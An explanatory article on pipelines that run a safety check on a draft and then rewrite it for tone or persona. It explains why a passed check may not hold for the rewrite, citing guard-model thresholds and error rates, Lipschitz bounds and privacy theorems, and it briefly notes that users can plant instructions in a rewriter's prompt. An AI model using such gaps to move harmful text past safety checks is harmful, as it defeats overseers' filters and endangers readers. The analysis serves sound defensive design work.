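# Rewriting Text After a Safety Check: Does the Check Still Hold?

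## What is a check-then-rewrite pipeline?

A check-then-rewrite pipeline is a text-generation system that checks a draft for safety before rewriting it. One component produces the draft. A safety check scores it, and the system either blocks it or lets it through. If the draft passes, a second model, the rewriter, changes its tone, persona, reading level or language. The user reads only the rewritten version, not the draft that passed the check.

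Such pipelines suit customer-service assistants that must keep to a brand's voice, and games and fiction, where every character needs a manner of speaking. Engineers built text generators from separate components long before large language models, which helps explain why a pipeline would check one text and publish another.

### What to say and how to say it

Reiter and Dale (2000), in *The Architecture of a Natural Language Generation System*, argued that a large generator is easier to build and debug as a set of modules. If one module selects the information and another puts it into words, two teams can work independently. The second module may also be reusable in other applications because it depends less on the application.

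*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the classical design that grew out of this, which has three stages. Document planning selects the information and puts it in order. Microplanning groups the information into sentences and chooses the words, including the expressions that refer to people and things. Surface realisation applies the grammar to produce the actual sentences.

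Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, gives an example of this division, a program that his company Arria built to write weather forecasts for the UK Met Office. The numerical weather model gives a chance of rain below 5 per cent for the whole period, so the program derives that the day will be dry. In document planning, it chooses to mention the dry weather and to contrast it with the cloud that arrives later. In microplanning, it picks the phrase "staying dry". In realisation, it capitalises "Staying" because the word opens the sentence. A person could check the forecast right after document planning by reading the list of facts, because the later rules only put those facts into words and, bugs aside, cannot add any.

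In the classical design, information passes only forward, from one module to the next. Reiter's 1994 paper, *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, found this in all five of the applied systems it surveyed, although their theoretical backgrounds were very different. Reiter explained this partly by the number of interfaces that must be built and debugged. A one-way pipeline of N modules has N − 1 interfaces, a two-way pipeline has 2(N − 1), and a system in which every module exchanges information with every other has N(N − 1). With five modules, the totals are 4, 8 and 20.

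In a one-way pipeline, a later module can spoil a sound decision made by an earlier one. Reiter takes an example from the linguists Danlos and Namer. The French pronouns *le* and *la* both shrink to *l'* before a vowel. The module that picks the pronoun runs before the word order exists, so it may choose a clear *la* that the realiser then turns into an ambiguous *l'*. Reiter's answer was that readers will work out the meaning from context in the great majority of cases, and that the system can avoid pronouns where clarity is essential. The 2017 survey calls the general problem the generation gap, meaning that early decisions have unforeseen consequences later in the pipeline. In a check-then-rewrite pipeline, one of those early decisions is a safety verdict. Accepting occasional errors looks sensible for pronouns, but it needs a separate justification when a mistake could hurt someone.

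As Reiter points out, a neural network that goes from data to text in a single step still has to settle content, structure and wording, but it does so internally. Some developers separate these decisions again by using two models. In the pipeline from *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in a structured record of what a conversation will contain. The program validates the record against a schema, and GPT-5-mini, which writes better conversation, turns it into dialogue. The stated benefit, as with older pipelines, is that separate stages make failures easy to isolate. The validation covers format, not safety, but it happens where an upstream safety check would, after the content is chosen and before the dialogue is written.

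### One message, start to finish

Suppose a health company runs an assistant with a cheerful house style. A user asks about a sleeping medicine, and the first model writes this draft:

> This medicine can help some adults sleep. Do not take it with alcohol.

The draft goes to the upstream check, the safety check that comes before any rewriting. In current systems this is often a guard model, a model that its developers have trained to score prompts or responses for safety. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, spell out how their guard model gets from a text to a verdict. The first word of its output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the model computes a raw score, *z*, for each of the two. A standard formula turns the pair of scores into a probability:

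$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The operator picks a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and the verdict is "unsafe" when the probability of "unsafe" is at least τ. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as typical settings. If "safe" outscores "unsafe" by 2 points, the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.12 and the text passes at all three settings. If the lead is only 0.4 points, the probability is about 0.40, so the text fails at 0.3 but passes at 0.5 and 0.7.

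Some systems send uncertain cases for review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests and guards for Bangla, describes a classifier that scores how likely a user's prompt is to be unsafe and how uncertain the classifier is. The system refuses when the first score reaches 0.43, sends the prompt for review when the second reaches 0.45, and otherwise allows it. A stricter profile lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. Other guards check the response as it is being generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes one that takes in the user's prompt and the response, and produces a new probability after every token (a word or piece of a word). Once its decision rule fires, the verdict stays "unsafe" whatever follows. The application can then stop the stream, substitute a safe reply, or call in a reviewer.

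The draft about the medicine passes. The rewriter receives it along with an instruction to sound warm and playful. Tone here is the attribute, the property the rewriter has to set. It returns:

> This little helper will have you sleeping soundly! Best not mixed with a nightcap.

The system sends that text to the user. Neither version contains the insults or abuse that a toxicity filter checks for.

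### What a verdict can get wrong

A check produces a false negative when it passes an unsafe text and a false positive when it flags a safe one. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Developers usually summarize performance with an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that are flagged.

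No current guard is near perfect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards on prompt and response moderation. The guard it introduces has the best overall F1 score, 84.91, and an older model called WildGuard scores 84.83. These averages hide weaknesses on particular kinds of prompts. On a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", WildGuard's accuracy was only 77 per cent, so it flagged nearly one in four.

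An average score can also obscure false negatives. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes decision rules that flag a response only after a long run of high scores. These rules do well on benchmarks whose unsafe responses are long, but they cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Few test sets contain many such answers, so missing them barely lowers the F1 score.

The upstream check in these pipelines scores a system's response rather than a user's question, and several guards do markedly worse on responses. In the tests that Wang and Li report, LlamaGuard3-8B averages 76.2 on English prompts and 62.2 on English responses, and WildGuard drops from 83.6 to 76.8. The prompt and response datasets differ, so some of the gap may come from the data. Wang and Li's own guard scores highest on responses, at 88.5, but they ran the test themselves.

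This is a reason to distinguish a check's verdict, which is its output, from whether the text is safe. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the company Goodfire, records the two as separate labels. The filter label is the classifier's flag, and it alone decides what the system does. The harm label is the reference judgement of whether the content is unsafe, and the study uses it to score the system's actions. For the main benchmark of 1,250 conversations, trained people assigned the harm labels. Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the records, the team settled disagreements by consensus, and then one of the annotators labelled the rest.

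Even a careful harm label covers only the kinds and severity of harm it was defined for. In that benchmark, a text counts as harmful if it reaches medium severity for sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm. Other lists include more risks. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats toxicity as one of several risks and puts misleading information, including bad medical or legal advice, in a separate category. It also notes that whether a text is harmful can depend on its context. For example, "I agree with you" is harmless on its own but can be harmful as a reply to an abusive remark. A pass therefore means that one model, using one threshold and one list of harms, did not flag this text in this context.

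### Two working designs

Rasa makes a toolkit for building chatbots that includes a rewriter as a standard part. A designer writes a fixed reply, or template, such as an apology for being unable to help. When the chatbot uses the template, a language model rewords it to fit the conversation. According to Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser*, the feature is off by default for a designer's own replies and on for the stock replies that come with the toolkit, and one setting turns it on for all replies. The default model is a version of GPT-5.1. Its temperature, which controls how much the wording varies, is 0.3 on a scale up to 2.0. The rest of the assistant behaves as if the template had been sent unchanged.

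In this design, the upstream check is typically done by the designer who approved the template. Rasa's *Assistant Tone*, a guide to the same feature, says that the rephraser preserves the original meaning and factual content, but the reference page warns that the model will sometimes slightly alter the meaning, and that lowering the temperature makes this less likely. The reference page also describes a security problem. The rewriter's prompt contains the user's latest message and, by default, a summary of the conversation, so a user can insert instructions that may lead the assistant to give a reply its designer never intended.

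Rasa offers partial safeguards. A designer can switch rephrasing off for any reply, or write several fixed variants and let the program choose among them, which Rasa recommends when the wording must be guaranteed. The guide also suggests automated tests of whether rephrased replies stay relevant and agree with a reference text, with a pass mark of 0.90. These tests are part of end-to-end testing of the assistant and do not screen each message before it reaches a user.

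The other design rewrites neutral sentences in the voices of fictional characters. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) defines the task as *y = f(x, S)*, where *x* is a neutral sentence in Chinese, *S* is a description of the character's style and *y* is the sentence in character. The style description covers favourite words and punctuation, sentence structure, and traits such as emotional tone. This definition clearly separates content from style by requiring *y* to keep the proposition that *x* expresses. Zhu trains a small model to change the style while keeping the content.

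In one example, a neutral sentence says, in translation, that the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will go on training to get stronger. Zhu's model gives the character Zhongli nearly the same sentence in a more measured tone, with an added "merely". GLM-4.7, a larger general-purpose model working from a prompt, leaves out the weekend and the training. Its Zhongli says that the power of rock needs no arranging and that he will study alchemy to strengthen his contract with Liyue, a place in his fictional world. A check run before the rewrite would have scored only the neutral sentence, so it would have missed the alchemy and the contract. Zhu does filter harmful material, but while preparing the training data, which is even earlier than a check on the neutral sentence.

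### Three orders

Designers can arrange the same two parts, a check and a rewriter, in three ways.

Checking before rewriting, the order described so far, has three advantages. The system doesn't spend time rewriting drafts that the check blocks. If the drafts are templates, one approval can cover every conversation that uses the template, however many wordings the rewriter produces. And when the check flags something, the developers know that the problem is in the draft.

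If the system rewrites a message before checking it, it checks the text the user will read. However, it then has to run the check on every message, and it discards the rewriter's work whenever the check flags a problem. A flag is also harder to trace to its cause, since either the first model or the rewriter could have introduced the problem. This loses some of the ease of debugging that was a reason to separate the stages.

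A check, rewrite, re-check pipeline runs a safety check both before and after the rewrite. Hu and colleagues test a version in which a filter scores the model's response and sends it straight to the user if it passes. If the filter flags the response, a rewriter produces either a safe answer or a refusal that fits the question. The same filter then scores the new text once, and if it flags that too, the system blocks it without trying another rewrite. This rewriter is a safety tool that handles only flagged text. A tone or persona rewriter works on drafts that have already passed, but the same order of steps applies.

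A second check adds delay. In the internal tests of Hu and colleagues, choosing and producing a rewrite took an average of 0.467 seconds, while a call to the filter averaged between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds, depending on which side of the conversation it scored. The re-check therefore took longer than the rewrite, though they caution that such timings hold only for the machines tested. The user also sees nothing until the whole rewrite has been through the filter. The re-check provides what they call "consistency with the deployed filter, not ground-truth safety", which check-then-rewrite provides only for the draft.

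## When does a passed check carry over to the rewritten text?

A check on the draft is informative about the rewrite only as far as rewriting leaves the checked property alone. Suppose *x* is a draft, *R(x)* is the set of all texts that the rewriter could produce from it, and *P* is the checked property, for example "contains no insult". The verdict on the draft carries over if

$$P(y) = P(x) \quad \text{for every } y \in R(x)$$

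In a pipeline that discards flagged drafts, only half of this requirement matters. If the draft has the property, every possible rewrite must have it too.

Whether the condition holds depends on the property as much as on the rewriter. A program that converts text to lower case cannot add an insult, but it can destroy the property "prints the allergy warning in capitals". The playful rewriter in the sleeping-medicine example kept the message free of insults but lost the property "tells the reader not to drink", because a reader could easily take "best not mixed with a nightcap" as optional advice. An operator therefore has to name the property before relying on the upstream check.

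The condition is also hard to meet because it covers every possible rewrite. If the program picks from a handful of fixed variants, as Rasa's designers can arrange, a person can check them all in an afternoon. A language model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities from the same exponential formula as a guard model's verdict. An exponential is never exactly zero, so unless the program cuts off unlikely tokens, the model could produce any text up to the length limit, including harmful text. Taken literally, the condition then fails for almost any property of the wording, and the practical question is how often it fails.

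### How often harm gets through

Three rates determine the answer. Let *h* be the share of passed drafts that are harmful, which are the ones the check missed. Let *a* be the harm-introduction rate, the share of safe drafts that the rewriter turns into harmful texts, and *b* the harm-removal rate, the share of harmful drafts that it turns into safe ones. A harmful rewrite can come from a harmful draft that stayed harmful, which has probability *h*(1 − *b*), or from a safe draft that became harmful, which has probability (1 − *h*)*a*. No draft is in both groups, so the probabilities add:

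$$P(\text{harmful after rewrite} \mid \text{passed}) = h(1-b) + (1-h)a$$

Suppose a system produces 100,000 drafts and 2 per cent of them are harmful. The check catches 90 per cent of the harmful drafts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. Then 200 of the 2,000 harmful drafts pass, along with 97,020 of the 98,000 safe drafts, so 0.21 per cent of the 97,220 passed drafts are harmful.

Now suppose that *a* is 0.3 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent. The rewriter makes 20 of the 200 harmful drafts safe, which leaves 180, and turns about 291 safe drafts into harmful texts. Users receive about 471 harmful messages. That is 0.48 per cent of all the messages they receive, more than double the share of harmful drafts among those that passed.

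The check is still worth having, because without it the same rewriter would send out about 2,094 harmful messages. But improving the check further would have limited benefit. Even a check that caught every harmful draft would pass the 291 drafts that were safe until they were rewritten, and these account for 62 per cent of the harmful messages that are sent with the current check.

The result is very sensitive to *a*, because safe drafts vastly outnumber harmful ones. The other invented numbers stay the same in this table:

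| Harm-introduction rate *a* | Harmful messages | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0.19% |
| 0.02% | 199 | 0.21% |
| 0.1% | 277 | 0.28% |
| 0.3% | 471 | 0.48% |
| 1% | 1,150 | 1.18% |

The rewriter removes as much harm as it adds when *hb* = (1 − *h*)*a*. In this example, it breaks even when *a* is about 0.02 per cent, meaning it makes roughly one safe draft in 4,850 harmful. A better upstream check makes breaking even harder. If the check caught 99 per cent of harmful drafts, only 20 would pass, and the rewriter would break even only if it made roughly one safe draft in 48,500 harmful.

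Rates this low are difficult to measure. If the true value of *a* were 0.3 per cent, a test on 1,000 safe drafts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no harmful rewrites. Ruling out 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 1,000 safe drafts with no harmful rewrites, and ruling out 0.02 per cent takes about 15,000. Labelling errors add to the difficulty, because a judge who wrongly calls 1 per cent of safe rewrites harmful would raise about ten false alarms in the test of 1,000, when only about three rewrites would actually be harmful.

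The formula also requires values of *a* and *b* for the drafts that pass the check. Harmful drafts that pass are probably subtler than the ones the check catches, so a tester who estimates *b* from blatant abuse may get a figure that is too favorable. An average value of *a* can also mislead if some users are trying to cause trouble. For someone who plants instructions in the prompt of a rewriter like Rasa's, the rate could be far above the average.

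### How much room a margin gives

Some drafts only just pass a check and others pass easily. It seems reasonable to trust the easy passes more, and there is a precise version of this idea. Let *s(x)* be the score that a guard model gives a text, with a flag at the threshold τ or above. Suppose that the scores of two texts never differ by more than a constant *L* times the distance *d* between them:

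$$|s(x) - s(y)| \le L \cdot d(x, y)$$

Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. If the rewriter never moves a text by more than a distance *D*, the rewrite's score is at most *s(x)* + *LD*. The rewrite is therefore certain to pass whenever

$$s(x) < \tau - LD$$

Suppose again, with invented values, that τ is 0.5, *L* is 0.01 and *D* is 20. A draft that scores below 0.3 will keep its pass. If *D* is 60, the draft would have to score below −0.1. The score is a probability and can't be negative, so the bound can't guarantee that any draft will keep its pass.

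The argument requires a way to measure the distance between texts. The usual Lipschitz constant applies to lists of numbers. For text, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the Levenshtein distance as the substitute. This is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For example, "cat" and "cart" are at distance 1 because inserting an "r" turns the first into the second.

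Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate such a constant for small text classifiers. They bound how much each layer can magnify a difference, then multiply the bounds together. To certify how many edits a verdict can withstand, they divide the winning class's lead over the runner-up by the constant and round down. With a lead of 2.4 and a constant of 1, no two edits can change the verdict. This takes much less work than checking every edited version, since a single news item in their tests can have as many as 85,686 neighbours one edit away.

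The guarantees they obtained cover only small changes. Their best classifier sorted news items by topic correctly 74.8 per cent of the time. For 38.8 per cent of the items, it was right and they could prove that no single edit would change its answer. For two edits, the figure fell to 13.9 per cent. A tone rewriter changes dozens of characters even in a message as short as the one about the sleeping medicine.

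Obtaining the guarantee also lowers accuracy. On sentences from film reviews, ordinarily trained classifiers were right 86 to 89 per cent of the time, but their constants ranged from 129 to 2,850 and Abad Rocamora and colleagues could certify none of their answers. Holding the constant to 1 during training lowered accuracy to between 63 and 67 per cent, and they could still certify only 7 to 11 per cent of the sentences.

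All of these classifiers had a single convolutional layer, a simple design that scans a text through a short sliding window. Current guard models are mostly transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that their method does not cover transformers, which have no bounded Lipschitz constant in the usual sense, and that splitting text into tokens is a further obstacle. *L* = 1 works for any guard model that gives scores between 0 and 1, because two scores cannot differ by more than 1 and two different texts are at least one edit apart. But this value is useless because the draft would have to pass by more than 1, which is impossible on this scale.

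Nobody knows a useful value of *L* for a real guard model, and testing cannot supply one. The steepest change in score found across many pairs of texts is only a lower limit on *L*, because an untested pair may have a steeper one. Researchers can instead measure label flips directly, as a later section describes. An operator who already has the rewrite can also just score it.

Suppose, though, that someone did find a small *L*. The bound would then protect the verdict, which is a different thing from protecting the reader. Take these two sentences:

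> It is not safe to take this with alcohol.
>
> It is now safe to take this with alcohol.

The warning and the dangerous advice are one edit apart. With *L* at 0.01, the guard model has to score them within 0.01 of each other, so if the warning passes by more than 0.01, the dangerous advice also passes, and the guarantee still holds. A smaller *L* strengthens the guarantee but also makes the guard model less able to react to a single letter that reverses the meaning. False negatives carry over in the same way, so a harmful draft that passed by a wide margin will still pass after the rewrite.

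### Guarantees that outlast any processing

Some properties do survive whatever happens to a text afterwards. The best-known example comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing results drawn from personal data. Let *M* be a program that takes a database and produces an output with some randomness in it. Take any two databases *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

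$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one person hardly changes the chance of any output, so the output reveals little about whether that person was included or what their record contained.

The post-processing theorem extends this to anything made from the output. If *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private and *f* is any procedure that does not depend on the database, then running *f* on the output of *M* is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. To prove this, let *S* be any set of final texts and *T* the set of all outputs of *M* that *f* turns into a text in *S*. The final text is in *S* exactly when the output of *M* is in *T*, and the definition already covers every such *T*. If *f* makes random choices, it is a random mixture of fixed procedures, and the argument applies to each of them.

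A survey technique called randomised response illustrates this. A researcher asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore say "yes" with probability 3/4 if their true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. Either reply is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, which corresponds to ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.

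Now give the reply to a playful rewriter, which produces "Guilty as charged!" with probability *p* after a "yes" and *q* after a "no". The ratio of the probabilities of that sentence under the two truths is

$$\frac{\tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}q}{\tfrac{1}{4}p + \tfrac{3}{4}q} \le 3$$

The limit of 3 holds for any *p* and *q*, so no one needs to inspect the rewriter. But the theorem applies only if the rewriter has no other access to the respondent's data, such as the person's file in its prompt. The guarantee also covers only privacy, so a rewrite such as "Guilty as charged!" may well offend an innocent respondent.

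The data-processing inequality is a more general result about information. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, defines the mutual information *I(X, Y)* as the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If *Z* is the result of processing *Y*, then

$$I(X, Z) \le I(X, Y)$$

Processing can lose information about *X* but cannot create any. To prove it, Chodrow splits the information that *Y* and *Z* jointly carry about *X* in two ways:

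$$I(X,Z) + I(X,Y \mid Z) = I(X,Y) + I(X,Z \mid Y)$$

The last term is the extra information *Z* gives about *X* once *Y* is known, which is zero because *Z* was made from *Y* alone. The other conditional term cannot be negative, so *I(X, Z)* is at most *I(X, Y)*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds that the processing can be random, as long as *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*.

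Chodrow illustrates mutual information with playing cards. If all four suits are equally likely, there are two bits of uncertainty about the suit, and learning the colour removes one. Suppose a draft reads "The card is red" and a rewriter turns it into "A lovely heart!" The rewrite makes a more specific claim, but the rewriter has not seen the card and is guessing between hearts and diamonds. Readers who know how the rewriter works can get at most one bit about the suit from the rewrite.

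The inequality is useful for protecting secrets. If a draft contains no information about which patient it concerns, and the rewriter has no other source on the patient, the rewrite cannot reveal who the patient is. But the inequality does not limit what the rewrite claims. A rewriter can invent a dose without revealing any secret, and a reader may take that dose.

### What a language model adds

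Chodrow states the condition for the inequality in words: processing loses information "in the absence of additional information sources". A language model is an additional information source. Suppose that a draft warns, "Some household cleaners give off a dangerous gas when mixed." A rewriter with an instruction to be more vivid might name two of them, correctly, because the names were in its training data. The rewrite is then more informative about which cleaners to mix than the draft was. If *W* stands for everything the rewriter learned in training, the inequality guarantees only that

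$$I(X, Z) \le I(X, (Y, W))$$

and *W* may include a good deal of chemistry. The alchemy in Zhu's example was a harmless addition of the same kind.

A rewriter can break most safety properties without any outside knowledge. These properties usually require that a text not contain something, such as an insult, a dose or a set of instructions, and any program that can add words can add it. Differential privacy is different because it limits how strongly an output can depend on one person's data, and words from other sources do not increase that dependence. A guard model's approval of one draft gives no such guarantee about a rewrite.

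A passed check may no longer hold even if the rewriter can only delete words. For example, deleting one word turns "Do not take it with alcohol" into "Do take it with alcohol". Text that passes a check for banned words will still pass after whole words are deleted, because deletion cannot add a word. But a check for banned phrases may no longer hold, because deletion can bring separated words together to form a banned phrase.

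### Comparisons with software engineering

Programmers have run into the same problem with file names. *CWE-179*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes programs that validate an input and then modify it. In one example, a script that creates folders for users rejects any name containing "..", which means "go up one level" in a file path, and then removes any "~" from the names it accepts. An attacker can submit ".~.", which passes the check but becomes ".." when the script removes the "~".

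MITRE's *CWE-180* covers a narrower version of the mistake, in which a program validates an input before putting it into standard form. For example, a program that accepts only file paths beginning with "/safe_dir/" will accept "/safe_dir/../" and then resolve it to "/", the top of the file system. The fix is to put the path into standard form before validating it. MITRE also warns against decoding an input twice, since the second decoding can introduce something dangerous after the check. According to the entry, most reports concern file paths, but "the concept applies whenever validation occurs".

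The lesson about order also applies to check-then-rewrite pipelines, but the fix is weaker there. Validating a path after the last change solves the problem completely, because a path has one standard form and an exact test can determine whether it begins with "/safe_dir/". No such form or test exists for harmful messages, so a safety check at the end covers the right text but still makes mistakes, and a second check may repeat the errors of the first. The two weaknesses also involve an attacker who crafts an input to exploit the sequence of steps, whereas a tone rewriter can turn a safe draft into a harmful text without an attacker.

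In a time-of-check to time-of-use error, the object itself changes after the check. MITRE's *CWE-367* gives the example of a program with full system privileges that checks whether the user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between those steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link of the same name that points to a file the user has no right to change, and the program writes to that file instead.

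MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check, so that the program uses what it checked. If that is impossible, developers can shorten the gap between check and use, or check again after use. MITRE's most basic advice is to avoid checking before use at all. This limits the false sense of security the check creates, but does not repair the underlying fault.

That last warning suits check-then-rewrite pipelines well. The other remedies fit less well because the file changes by an accident of timing, whereas the pipeline is designed to rewrite the text. Shortening the gap doesn't help when the rewriter runs on every message, and locking the whole draft would prevent any rewriting. A designer can lock part of the draft, such as the sentence about alcohol. But unlike a locked file, a locked sentence can be affected by what is next to it, and the rewriter can weaken it by adding "The lawyers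 make us say this" in front.

Compiler engineers face a problem much closer to this one. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into code a machine can run, so it also rewrites a text that someone may already have checked. One way to make a compiler trustworthy is to prove that it always translates correctly. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman objected that such proofs are extremely complex and must be redone whenever the compiler is revised, which discourages improvement. They proposed validating each translation instead. After every run, an analyser compares the source with the output and produces either a proof that the output implements the source or a counterexample in which the two behave differently. A second program, simple enough for people to verify almost by reading it, then checks the proof.

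Pnueli and colleagues give the example of a small program that reads a number and counts down from it. If it reads 3, it outputs 3, 2, 1 and then reads another number. The compiled version takes many more steps and has extra variables, so they compare the two programs only at one chosen point in the compiled version's loop, where the variables correspond. The translation is correct if the values at that point always form a sequence that the source program allows. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the approach to the GNU C compiler, a widely used production compiler. His validator compares the program before and after each stage of compilation and works out the changes without help from the compiler.

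Per-run validation is appealing for language-model rewriters because no one can prove that a language model will always work correctly, and developers replace models often. But according to Pnueli and colleagues, the method needs a shared mathematical description of what both texts mean, an exact definition of a correct translation, and an automatic way to prove that a given pair meets it. Ordinary language has none of these in a form that covers everyday messages. Even choosing what to compare is hard. The compiler engineers could list the variables that mattered and ignore the rest, but in the message about the sleeping medicine, the playful tone is part of the danger. Developers can train models to judge whether a rewrite agrees with its draft, but those models make some errors and can't prove their judgments as a compiler validator can.

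Even a perfect comparison would not correct the upstream check's errors, because it tests only whether the rewrite matches the draft. In the invented example, blocking every rewrite that strayed from its draft would reduce both *a* and *b* to zero, since a rewrite that makes a harmful draft safe also strays from it. If the rewriter then tried again until each rewrite matched, all 97,220 messages would go out, including 200 harmful ones whose drafts the check had missed.

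## How far can meaning be separated from wording?

If a safety property depends only on what a text says, and a rewriter changes only how the text says it, then the verdict on the draft also holds for the rewrite. The argument is valid, but it assumes that a text's content can be distinguished from its wording. Philosophers and literary critics have argued about that for more than a century, and machine-learning researchers have tried to train models to separate the two.

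### Sense and colouring

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished between a word's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, the way it picks that thing out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses. He also recognised colouring, the feelings and associations a word brings without affecting whether a sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives his example of "dog" and "cur". The two words have the same sense and reference, so "A cur is howling" is true whenever "A dog is howling" is, but "cur" adds something like disgust.

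This suggests testing a rewriter by checking whether the draft and the rewrite are true in exactly the same circumstances. If they are, the rewriter has changed only the colouring.

Frege thought that colouring was subjective and that each hearer had to supply it. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that meaning is what speakers convey to listeners, so no part of it can be private. Christopher Hom added that a slur is derogatory whatever the person using it feels, which a private association can't explain. A defender of Frege could reply that a word is insulting if it tends to make competent listeners think badly of its target, just as a thing is yellow if it tends to look yellow to normal people in normal light. On that view, raters can largely agree about colouring and a classifier can learn to score it, as toxicity filters do.

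Frege's test doesn't apply to safety messages like "Do not take it with alcohol", because they are neither true nor false. The nearest substitute is to say that two warnings have the same content if exactly the same behaviour complies with both.

### What a sentence implies

Readers also act on what a text only implies. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. The reply is that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark implies something the speaker hasn't said, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who would be tempted by the money. Grice called this an implicature. Blome-Tillmann explains in *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* that a hearer infers it from the fact that someone made this remark in this context.

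Grice traced such inferences to maxims that cooperative speakers follow: give as much information as the conversation needs, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When people read in a leaflet that a medicine "can help some adults sleep", they infer that it doesn't help all of them, because a cooperative writer would have made the stronger claim if it were true.

Grice tested whether an implication comes from the content or the wording by asking whether it remains after rephrasing. He called an implicature nondetachable if every other way of saying the same thing also carries it. The hint that the medicine doesn't work for everyone is nondetachable, since "a portion of adults may sleep better with this" gives the same hint. But a critic who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" close to the score of a song implies that she sang badly, and if an editor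 changes this to "she sang the song", the criticism is lost. This implicature depends on the maxim of clarity, which Grice says is about how a speaker says something rather than what they say.

Some words, such as "therefore", carry an implication by convention. In Grice's example, a speaker calls a man "an Englishman" and "therefore, brave". Grice held that the speaker has said that the man is English and that he is brave, but has only indicated that one follows from the other. If it doesn't follow, the speaker has not, strictly speaking, said anything false. On Grice's account, a rewriter that turned "this tea is herbal and it is safe" into "this tea is herbal and therefore safe" would leave what is said unchanged. But the new sentence would imply that whatever is herbal is safe, which is false and dangerous.

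Grice's way of dividing these cases is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* rejects his 1961 claim that one such implicature is detachable from what is said, on the ground that speakers convey the extra point precisely by saying the sentence. If philosophers cannot agree on how to classify "therefore", a developer shouldn't expect a model to settle the question without further instructions.

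Grice also tested whether a speaker can cancel the implication without contradiction. If I say that something looks red to me, you may suspect that I have doubts, but I can add that I didn't mean to suggest any. Similarly, "best not mixed with a nightcap" suggests that mixing is allowed, but a writer could add "in fact, never do it" without contradiction, so the permission is only implied. A reader who acts on it will be just as ill as if it had been stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists misleading without lying among the uses of implicature, and a rewriter can mislead readers this way by accident.

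### The dispute in stylistics

In the study of literary style, dualism is the view that a writer can say the same thing in different ways. Richard Ohmann defended a version of it in *Generative Grammars and the Concept of Literary Style* (1964). He broke a long, winding passage by William Faulkner into short, simple sentences. He argued that the new version kept most of the content but no longer sounded like Faulkner, so the style must have been in the grammar he had undone.

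Monists deny that meaning can be separated from wording. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase* (1947), the critic Cleanth Brooks argued that no paraphrase can state what a poem means, because the poem's rhythm, images and tensions are part of its meaning. He allowed that paraphrases are useful as pointers, as long as readers don't mistake them for the poem.

Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short took a middle position in *Style in Fiction* (1981). They used "sense" for what a paraphrase preserves and "significance" for everything a text communicates, both sense and stylistic value. Their view is close to dualism, but they accepted that a change of style always changes part of what the reader receives.

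For safety, the right view depends on the kind of message. A statement that a tablet contains 5 milligrams keeps its meaning under almost any rephrasing. But a reply to someone whose father has just died is more like one of Brooks's poems, because most of its meaning depends on the wording.

### Five kinds of safety property

Whether a claim is false depends mainly on its content. "Antibiotics cure flu" is false in a formal register, in a pirate's voice and in Portuguese. Similarly, working instructions for making a poison still work when they are reworded or translated accurately. If the rewriter keeps the content, the safety check's verdict is as accurate for the new text as it was for the original. If the check missed a falsehood, better wording may make that falsehood more persuasive.

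Slurs and insults belong to wording, so a rewriter can add them without changing the content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pair "Mary is English" and "Mary is a Limey", which for Frege are true in the same circumstances. A comparison of facts alone would therefore accept the second as a rewrite of the first. Friendly intentions don't help much, because someone who says they love a group but names it with a slur has still used the slur offensively. A rewriter asked to sound friendly could make the same mistake.

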